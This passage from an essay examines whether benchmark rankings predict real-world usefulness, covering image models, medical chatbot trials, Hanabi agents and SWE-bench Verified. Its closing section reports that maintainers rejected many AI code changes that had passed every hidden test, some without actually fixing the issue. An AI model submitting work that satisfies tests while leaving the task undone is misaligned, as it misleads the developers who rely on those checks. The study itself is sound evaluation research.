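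Fang and colleagues also repeated an earlier test on CIFAR-10 and found the usual strong correlation, so their procedure did not cause the discrepancy. They suspect the cause is the source of the images. The earlier research that found that ImageNet rankings carry over used 12 datasets, all collected from the web.

A slope near zero means that a lead on ImageNet no longer predicted better results on these tasks, not that the ranking reversed. The ImageNet leader was rarely a disastrous choice, but a buyer might pay to run a bigger model for no benefit. Model rankings on the six practical datasets were more similar to each other than to the ImageNet ranking. For four of the six, a model's average on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did. Rankings therefore carried over to some extent between practical tasks, which is encouraging for anyone willing to build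 a benchmark from such tasks.

### Small leads and changing conditions

The statistician David Hand had already argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that new classifiers beat old ones by small margins, and that ordinary differences between the laboratory and the workplace are large enough to erase those margins.

Hand first showed how much a simple method achieves. He chose ten datasets at random and compared the best published result on each with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates two groups with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If *m*₀ is the error rate of always guessing the commonest class, *m*_L that of the linear method and *m*_T that of the best method, the linear method's share of the possible improvement is

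(*m*₀ − *m*_L) / (*m*₀ − *m*_T)

On a dataset of image segments, guessing has an error rate of 76%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method therefore reduces the error rate by 67.7 percentage points from guessing, which is 91% of the best method's 74.6-point reduction. Across the ten datasets, this share ranged from 85% to 100%.

Hand thought the remaining improvement was fragile. The people a classifier is used on differ from those in its training data, and they keep changing. The definition of the classes may change too, as when a bank redefines a bad customer. Researchers usually assume that all errors are equally serious, which he thought was rarely right. And a researcher who knows one method well can get more out of it than out of its rivals, so the comparison may partly reflect the researcher's skill. On a diabetes dataset, a complicated method had the lowest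 error rate, 19.8%, compared with 22.1% for the linear method. If a change in the patients raised the complicated method's error rate by three points more than the linear method's, the order would reverse.

Jerome Friedman, a statistician who had developed several of the newer methods, agreed with most of these premises but rejected the conclusion. The linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one on six of Hand's ten datasets, and nearly six times as many on the image segments. In his *Comment* (2006), Friedman gave the example of a program that reads postcodes. If it makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected letters, regardless of how much of the possible improvement the program achieves. He also saw no reason to expect old methods to cope better with changing conditions. Most modern methods have a setting that limits how closely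 they fit the training data, and a user who expects conditions to change can make that limit stricter.

In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted the postcode example but pointed out that handwriting changes slowly. He recommended methods that generally do well, even if they seldom come first. That is sensible advice for a buyer who cannot predict how conditions will change, though the buyer still needs benchmarks to identify those methods.

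In Hand's table, the simple method ties twice, loses eight times, and never wins. The statistician Robert Stine, in his own *Comment*, agreed that simple models achieve a lot, but had expected Hand to give more examples of complex models failing. Hand therefore shows that a small lead could easily vanish, but not how often it does.

Later work gives stronger support to his point about unequal skill. Liao and colleagues list several fields in which an old method, once properly tuned, beat its supposed successors, so the published ranking was wrong even on the benchmark. In recommender systems, which suggest films or products, a standard older technique outperformed all the newer ones in two studies. In document search, a method from 2004 was better than every neural network published up to 2019.

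### Which conclusions a score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka's account of validity helps to sort out these results because it separates conclusions that people usually draw together. Four of the inferences they distinguish matter to someone choosing a method, and each depends on its own conditions.

| Inference | From the score to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | New cases of the same kind | The test cases are a random sample, numerous enough and independent of the method |
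| Extrapolation | Related benchmarks | Results are stable across other data, and one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | The task itself, such as recognising images | The benchmark covers the task, and the metric reflects success at it |
| Decision | Using the method | The rule for choosing reflects people's gains and losses, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

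For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find the first inference well supported. They accept the second for rankings but reject it for score levels, because accuracy drops sharply even on similar images. The third is only partly justified. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, and the gaps between models shrank when experts supplied all the correct labels.

The results from clinics and farms suggest a narrower version of Freiesleben and Zezulka's second inference. An ImageNet ranking is good evidence of how models will rank on other photographs from the web, and of large differences between generations of models. It is weak evidence of how models that are already good will rank on medical or agricultural images.

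The decision inference is separate from the other inferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that a correct reading of a score does not by itself justify acting on it, and that someone can reject a method without having misread its score.

### Changing the metric

In melanoma detection, how well ImageNet results carried over depended on the metric. The competition that supplied Fang and colleagues' data scored programs by how well they ranked malignant spots above harmless ones, and models that did better on ImageNet did hardly any better on that measure. When Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy instead, the models' ranking matched their ImageNet ranking more closely.

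Doctors have a metric designed for choosing between such programs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis in 2006 as a way to judge a medical prediction by the decisions it leads to. Its central quantity is

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *n* is the number of patients, TP the number of ill patients the program finds and FP the number of false alarms. The threshold *p* is the chance of illness at which a person would be undecided about having a follow-up. Someone with a threshold of 10% would accept nine needless follow-ups to find one ill patient. Each false alarm therefore counts as 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of a found illness.

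Classifier A from the earlier example found 40 of 100 ill patients and raised 40 false alarms, while B found 80 and raised 110. At a threshold of 10%, A's net benefit per 1,000 patients is 40 − 40/9 = 35.6 and B's is 80 − 110/9 = 67.8. B does as much good as a program that finds about 68 ill patients and raises no false alarms. The analysis also includes the two policies that need no program.

| Threshold | Classifier A | Classifier B | Follow up everyone | Follow up no one |
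|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39.2 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 35.6 | 67.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 13.3 | 6.7 | −500 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −30 | −800 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these figures for every threshold. The curves for A and B cross at *p* = 4/11, or about 36%, which is the same switching point as before, expressed as a threshold. A ranks first on accuracy, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% because it counts both errors equally. But at that threshold, shown in the bottom row, A is no better than following up nobody.

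Most medical programs give each patient a probability instead of a label. Raising *p* then also raises the probability needed to trigger an alarm, so the analyst has to count TP and FP again at each threshold. Doctors and patients don't need to agree on a single value of *p*. If their thresholds are all between 5% and 20%, B is better for all of them.

This also weakens Hand's argument that uncertainty about costs makes small improvements irrelevant. A classifier that is slightly better at every plausible cost is worth having, even if nobody knows which cost is right. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, describes a related way to compare classifiers when neither the costs nor the class proportions are known, and calls it an important exception to Hand's case. Neither method helps if the patients in the test differ from those in the clinic.

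Language models can also decline to answer, so their metric has to distinguish answering wrongly from declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, gave a wrong answer to 59% of the factual questions it did not answer correctly and declined the rest. The firm reported a figure of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

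To see how such rates affect a choice, imagine two programs with the same two guess rates and invented accuracies, each answering 100 questions.

| | Program G | Program H |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 45 |
| Guess rate on the rest | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 23.6 | 2.2 |
| No answer | 16.4 | 52.8 |

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points. G then scores 60 − 23.6*c* and H scores 45 − 2.2*c*, so G is better if *c* is below 0.70 and H is better if it is above. In a pub quiz, where wrong answers lose no points, G wins by 15 points. A pharmacist who looks up doses might set *c* at 10, which gives G a score of −176 and H a score of 23.

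Programs shouldn't be ranked by guess rate alone, because the rate counts only the questions a program fails to get right. If G knew 97 of the 100 answers, it would make fewer than two errors, and almost everyone should prefer it to H. The harm from an error also depends on whether the user checks answers. Someone who checks every answer in a reference book loses a minute to a wrong one, while someone who acts on it at once may lose much more.

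### Changing the judge

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its public ranking pools everybody's votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) asked how well that ranking fits individual users. They used a public set of votes on 20 models from 13,383 users, and calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times.

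They did this in two ways. Elo ratings, which come from chess, move a model up or down by at most 32 points after each vote, depending on how surprising the result was. The Bradley–Terry model gives each model *a* a strength β and assumes that

probability that *a* beats *b* = β*a* / (β*a* + β*b*)

Bradley–Terry finds the model strengths that make a user's votes most probable. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Under Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

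Both calculations used the same votes, so a gap as wide as 0.43 to 0.04 calls for caution. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley–Terry picks up personal tastes that Elo smooths away, but it could also be picking up noise. If a model appears in only two of a user's comparisons and she votes for it both times, the formula sets no limit on its estimated strength, so those two votes put it at the top of her list.

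A rough calculation shows how much noise to expect. The average user asked 59 questions. With two models per question and 20 models in all, each model took part in about six comparisons. Suppose that a user's true rates of preferring the various models have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Six comparisons measure each rate with a typical error of about 20 points. A user who agreed perfectly with the overall ranking would then show a correlation of only about

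15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

and a user with 25 questions would show about 0.43. The 15 points are a guess, but the calculation suggests that noise could account for much of the disagreement under Elo.

One could check how reliable each user's ranking is by splitting her votes at random into two halves and comparing the two resulting rankings. If they barely agree, her low correlation with everyone else means little. Gârbacea and colleagues' main results do not include this check. Their confidence intervals, such as 0.39 to 0.48 for Elo, show how precisely they know the average over users, not how reliable each user's ranking is.

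They do offer other evidence that tastes differ. A program given a user's topics and writing style predicted her Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ratings did, and her Bradley–Terry strengths with 12% less. But they tested it on just 18 users and chose its design by its results on the same 18, which tends to overstate its accuracy. People surely differ in which model suits them. Still, a user with 25 votes would probably choose better by adjusting the public ranking a little than by relying on her own votes alone, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler pull noisy estimates towards the average.

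Pooled human judgement can agree quite closely with a conventional test. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, put together seven tests of Estonian and compared the results with human votes. The voters read pairs of anonymous answers from 12 models to 57 open-ended questions, such as requests for writing or reasoning. The share of comparisons a model won had a correlation of 0.86 with its score on multiple-choice questions from Estonian school exams, and 0.80 with its score on a test of word meanings. The correlation was only 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news.

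Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first both on the exams and with the human judges, but the two rankings had large differences further down. GPT-4o tied for second on the exams and came sixth with the judges, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B came seventh on the exams and fourth with the judges. With only twelve models, a measured correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.96.

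The low figure for news summaries may be due more to the metric than the task. The test compares a summary's wording with that of a journalist's summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly. The origin of a test also matters. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite Korean research in which a test written for Korea correlated at 0.94 with human rankings of models, compared with 0.86 for a translated American test.

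If some questions predict people's preferences better than others, a benchmark could give those questions more weight. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried this with about 21,000 questions and more than 4,000 models. Each model's score is a weighted sum of its results on the questions:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_M*x*_M

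An ordinary benchmark weights every question equally. Gutierrez and colleagues instead adjusted the weights using pairs of small and medium-sized models in which one was preferable to the other. Whenever the preferred model scored too low, the procedure shifted weight towards the questions on which it had done better. They then used the final weights to rank the largest models, which had not been used to set them.

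In one setting, where the aim was to match a ranking by helpfulness, the correlation for the largest models rose from 0.15 with equal weights to 0.71 with adjusted weights. The benchmark therefore contained the necessary information, but equal weighting had hidden it. In another setting, the correlation rose only from 0.04 to 0.33, barely above the 0.31 from using only the most suitable task.

However, Gutierrez and colleagues did not collect preferences from users. They simulated them with reward models, programs that other researchers had trained to imitate human or AI ratings of answers. The weights therefore match a proxy for what people want, and the two settings differed only in which reward model supplied it. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, and few hospitals or firms could collect their staff's opinions of that many models. Twenty models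 were enough when the researchers picked them with hindsight, but nobody yet knows how to pick them in advance.

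## Controlled experiments with people using the system

People's votes on a chatbot's answers show which answer they like, but not whether it helped them do anything. To find that out, researchers give people a task, let them use the system and score how well they do. If researchers assign people to systems at random, the groups should be alike on average, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the systems.

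### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested medical advice from LLMs in a controlled experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being a patient at home, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

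The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A fourth group, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved.

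| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

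On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users'. For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be. Chatbot users chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

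Much of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out important information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding on the brain. The one who added that the headache had come on suddenly got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while GPT-4o advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

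The models themselves made some of the mistakes. One model recommended an Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain, and others gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details.

A second loss came after the model gave its advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but at most about half of those mentions can have reached the participants' answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked the right suggestions only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random.

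The scoring may slightly exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that listed several possibilities had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one. But the control group was scored the same way, so the scoring cannot explain why people with a search engine did better than people with a chatbot.

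### Whether the order of the models changed

The experiment is strong evidence that models' score levels when tested alone do not hold when people use them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether rankings hold. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when tested alone, and Command R+ was worst. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but this may not be a real reversal, because each model's figure has a margin of about six points either way and the intervals overlap. Command R+'s users ended up with the fewest relevant conditions in their answers, so the model that was last alone was also last in use. The other two models were too close to separate.

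For the choice of action, GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 16 points when the models were tested alone. The published test statistics imply that, with users, each chatbot group was within about two points of the control group, so GPT-4o and Llama 3 differed by about three points at most. GPT-4o may still have been ahead, but a participant would have gained very little from getting it instead of Llama 3.

The experiment was too small to establish the order of the methods anyway. With 600 answers per group and success rates near 43%, researchers can reliably detect only differences of at least about eight percentage points. To detect a three-point difference, they would need more than 4,000 answers per group.

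All three chatbots did worse at identifying conditions than the control group's usual methods. Someone at home with a headache can also use a search engine, which does not appear on a leaderboard of language models. A buyer who asks only which model ranks first can therefore miss the more important comparison, which is between the models and the methods people already use.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without people could have predicted the results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the questions on a condition right, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario. Using a language model to simulate the participants did not predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different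 scenarios than real people did. Both checks compared scenarios rather than models, so they do not show whether an exam would rank the three models correctly.

### The dispute over newer models and test formats

All three models date from 2024. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, said that the company had phased out the tested model and that its newer ones were significantly better at health questions. A family doctor who co-authored the study argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Those studies concern triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care.

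The best-known triage result comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too low a level of care in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that figure was due to the way the program was tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the program choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and had forbidden it to ask questions. Their figure came from just four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 variants.

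Fraile Navarro's team gave six newer models the original 60 case descriptions, either in their original wording or in wording closer to how a patient would write. The team asked for either a letter choice or a free-text answer, and two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording and answer | Emergencies rated too low | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
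| Original, letter | 17% | 81.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Original, free answer | 35% | 80.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Patient's, free answer | 50% | 78.7% | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Patient's, letter | 21% | 84.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

All of the answers behind the 50% in the third row fell in category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A typical one told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home blood test came out high. The scoring rule counted these answers as failures, although a doctor who checked two of them considered them safe. When the same models had to answer the same messages with a category letter, they mostly chose D.

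Asking for a letter could also make models look worse. In an earlier test with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but did so all 25 times in free text. GPT-5.2 went from 4 out of 25 to 25 out of 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Ranking the models on the lettered version would have put the Claude models far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, even though all four always gave the right advice in free text.

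On the full set of 60 cases, the leader changed with every format, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first to fifth when both the wording and the answers were free. But no leader was more than about four points ahead, and each model gave at most 120 answers per format, so chance could easily explain these changes.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue convincingly against treating 51.6% as a property of newer models. Their study had no human participants, so it does not undermine Bean's main finding. Bean's participants chose the course of action themselves, so nobody had to translate a chatbot's conditional advice into a letter.

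Some evidence suggests that newer models still give advice too early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four scripts that open with a vague message, such as one from a patient who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and sent them to three models in July 2026. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines, though the script later reveals that the patient is diabetic and has skipped an insulin injection.

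The researchers then added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, and the early advice disappeared from all 12 replies. The models still did not reliably ask about the decisive fact. This small demonstration used scripted patients, but it suggests that a chatbot's usefulness depends partly on instructions that model rankings leave out.

### Strong and weak models in users' hands

Bean's three models scored within nine points of each other at naming conditions, so the experiment could not show much about what happens to a large lead when people use the models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared two models that were further apart, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recruited 650 online workers to answer 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement with a chatbot's help. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice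 benchmark, and workers earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. Its lead fell to nine points among people who used the chatbot right away, and to five among people who first tried each question themselves. The model that did better on the benchmark also did better with users, but by a much smaller margin.

The gap narrowed for two reasons. Users often typed only part of a question, which made GPT-4o less accurate than when it received the full text. They also noticed some of the chatbot's mistakes, which helped the smaller model more because it made more of them. People who can get the smaller model free may reasonably decide that five points are not worth paying for, but a student whose place at university depends on the exam may decide to pay.

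Many leaderboards make a model reply with a single letter. Scores obtained that way differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer freely, which is an easy change, cut the difference to 10 points. Even so, the questions a model tended to get wrong when tested alone were often not the ones its users got wrong. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if using the chatbot had been like testing it alone.

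In a later experiment, the largest of three models did better than the second-largest when tested without people, but not significantly better when people used them. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, had 112 people answer nine questions about a flight manual of over 400 pages. The participants used an assistant that searched the manual for relevant passages and wrote an answer from them, using a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. People with the 3-billion model did significantly worse than those with either of the larger models.

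Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the largest model. Still, the second-ranked model, with 8 billion parameters, could well be the best in practice for a company with confidential documents, because the company can run it on its own computers.

These participants also did better than the assistant alone, whereas Bean's did much worse than the chatbots alone. A likely reason is that these participants could check the assistant's answers against the manual, which was open beside the chat, and the passages behind each answer, which were shown on the screen. Bean's participants, who had imaginary illnesses, had nothing comparable to check the chatbot's suggestions against.

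Two larger experiments covered 13 models each and reached different conclusions about quality. Both used training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, as a rough guide to its ability. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators worked either with a model or without help. Models that ranked higher by compute also helped the translators more. With ten times as much compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

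Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Experts graded the work on analytical and writing tasks from 0 to 7. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best model's answers averaged above 6. But people who used a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people working without one. People with weak models improved the model's draft, while people with the strongest models made it worse.

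A buyer who cared only about quality therefore had no reason to choose a high-ranking model. But each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8%, which a benchmark of answer quality does not measure, so a manager who pays by the hour would still benefit from the newer model.

Merali suggests that people stop once their work is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. The pay makes this explanation doubtful. A grade of 5 doubled a participant's earnings, and the average grade was below 5, so people with the best models would usually have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Perhaps they could not tell that it was better than their own revision, much as Bean's participants could not tell which of a chatbot's suggestions was right.

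The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes, and participants could use the models only through a text chat. Current models often work through much longer tasks with little help, and people who leave more of the work to them have fewer chances to make the result worse.

### Playing cards with an AI partner

In all of these experiments a person asks and a model answers, but in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the two are partners. The players build stacks of cards in the right order and earn up to 25 points as a team. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and they may communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in the partner's hand.

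Developers usually test Hanabi programs, called agents, without people. In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with a different agent, either trained separately by the same method or built in an unrelated way. Cross-play is harder because two copies can rely on conventions that other agents don't share. For instance, both copies might treat a hint about red as a signal to play the newest card.

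*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) measured these scores for a range of agents and then had 241 people play with eight of the agents.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
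| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | – | 6.2 |
| RandomBot | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. They then rated each agent's teamwork by answering questions about trust, understanding and predictability, and their answers added up to a score out of 35.

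Other-Play and Any-Play were the best partners for unfamiliar agents, but people gave them low ratings. The Off-Belief agents, whose training discourages private codes, received some of the highest ratings. The winner at self-play would have been a good choice of partner for people, and the winner at cross-play with other methods would have been a bad one, even though cross-play seems more like playing with a stranger.

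The correlations with people's ratings were weak, especially without RandomBot, which makes legal moves at random and which almost any measure would put last.

| Measure | All agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

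Without RandomBot, an extra point in the game was associated with a rise of only 0.2 in the teamwork rating. One reason is that people reacted strongly to mistakes they could see. They could click a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. Of the clicks made after an agent played a card, 43% were for a card that was certain to fail given the information the agent had. Such mistakes were rare when the agents played each other, but a rise of one percentage point in how often an agent discarded a playable card was associated with a drop of about nine points in its rating.

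A good move can also look like a blunder. Siu and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in a famous game of Go, which observers first thought was a mistake and later recognised as the turning point of its victory. An AI partner in Hanabi that makes such moves may raise the score and still lose a person's trust.

The low correlations are also partly a matter of statistics. An agent's self-play score is the same for everyone who plays with it, while people's ratings of the same agent differ. Suppose the agents' average ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual ratings vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 8. Even a test that predicted every agent's average perfectly would then have a correlation with individual ratings of only

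3 / √(3² + 8²) = 0.35

The results therefore show that an agent's performance in self-play is a poor predictor of how much a particular person will like it. They are weaker evidence that self-play ranks the agents in the wrong order.

### Preferring a system and being helped by it

A person can prefer a partner who helps them less. The Hanabi players earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so a player who wanted the money should have preferred the partner they scored highest with, even if it was annoying. For a player who wanted a pleasant game, the teamwork rating would be a better measure than the score. The experiment measured both, but the players were not asked which they cared about more.

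In medicine, users' opinions of a system can differ from their results in a more worrying way. After Bean's experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, though they had identified fewer relevant conditions. They never learned the right answers, so they could not tell how well they had done.

Ratings were just as unreliable a guide to accuracy in Froma's experiment. People rated the 70-billion-parameter model significantly higher than the 8-billion one, although their answers were about equally accurate with either. They gave the worst answers with the smallest model but did not rate it significantly lower than the others. A firm that surveyed its staff would have learned little about which model helped them answer correctly.

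Whether people like a system still matters, because it can affect how much the system helps them over time. Participants in an experiment have to use the system they are given, but employees and patients can often stop using theirs. Even a very accurate assistant does people little good if they abandon it after a week.

### From imaginary patients to real ones

In a laboratory experiment, every group gets the same tasks, and the researchers know the correct answers. This let Bean's team trace an answer from the model through the conversation to the participant, which would be very hard with patients who had not yet been diagnosed. But the participants were describing symptoms they did not have. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, told CNA that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A real patient can say whether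 the pain is getting worse, which might improve the advice, but may also be too frightened or ill to read a long reply.

Results also depend on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial from early 2025, students with a language model diagnosed written cases better than students who had only books and websites. Medical training probably helps people recognise which details to give a model and which of its suggestions to take seriously.

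Medical training does not fully prevent reliance on wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 doctors make 736 decisions on skin conditions before and after they saw a model's advice. The advice made the doctors more accurate overall, but they sometimes relied on it when it was wrong. The experimenters could measure this because they had included wrong answers on purpose, which they could hardly do with real patients.

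Evidence from real patients is more encouraging than Bean's results, though less conclusive. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises research in which patients who used an AI symptom checker became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. A program that asks about symptoms in order may avoid the incomplete messages that Bean's participants typed into an empty text box.

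Google's chatbot has also taken medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). The doctors watching never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Google's parent company paid for the study. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patients would have done as well with a nurse, a questionnaire or a different chatbot.

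Trials with patients can measure benefits that a medical exam does not. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go without one. It compared the two groups on the length of the consultation, the coordination of care and how easily doctor and patient communicated. But like the other two studies of real patients, it tested a single system. To learn whether the higher-ranked of two chatbots serves patients better, researchers would have to assign some patients to each.

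## Software development: expert review and workplace trials

Before a change to a shared program takes effect, another developer usually reads it and decides whether to accept it. Researchers can therefore ask experts to judge the same work a benchmark has scored. Companies and websites also keep detailed records of what developers produce, so researchers can follow thousands of people as they start to use AI tools.

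### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench Verified, for years the most widely quoted coding benchmark, consists of 500 tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each task starts with an issue, which is a report of a fault or a request for a feature. A model receives the issue and the code from before a human developer resolved it, and has to write a change that fixes the fault or adds the feature.

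OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a computer scores a model's code change by running two sets of tests that are hidden from the model. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the change fixes the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the change, which shows that it has not broken anything else they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

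The tests are a proxy for what a project's developers want, which is code that works and that they can read, correct and build on for years. Tests detect only the faults that somebody thought to check for, and clumsy code can pass them as easily as clear code.

### Four maintainers review 296 changes

In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a comparison of these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. METR did not tell them who had written each change, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style.

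The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged into their code. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good work often fails a second review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

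The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect that person's strictness.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not properly fix the issue even though they had passed every test. Failing to fix the issue is more serious than wordy code, which a project could tidy up later.

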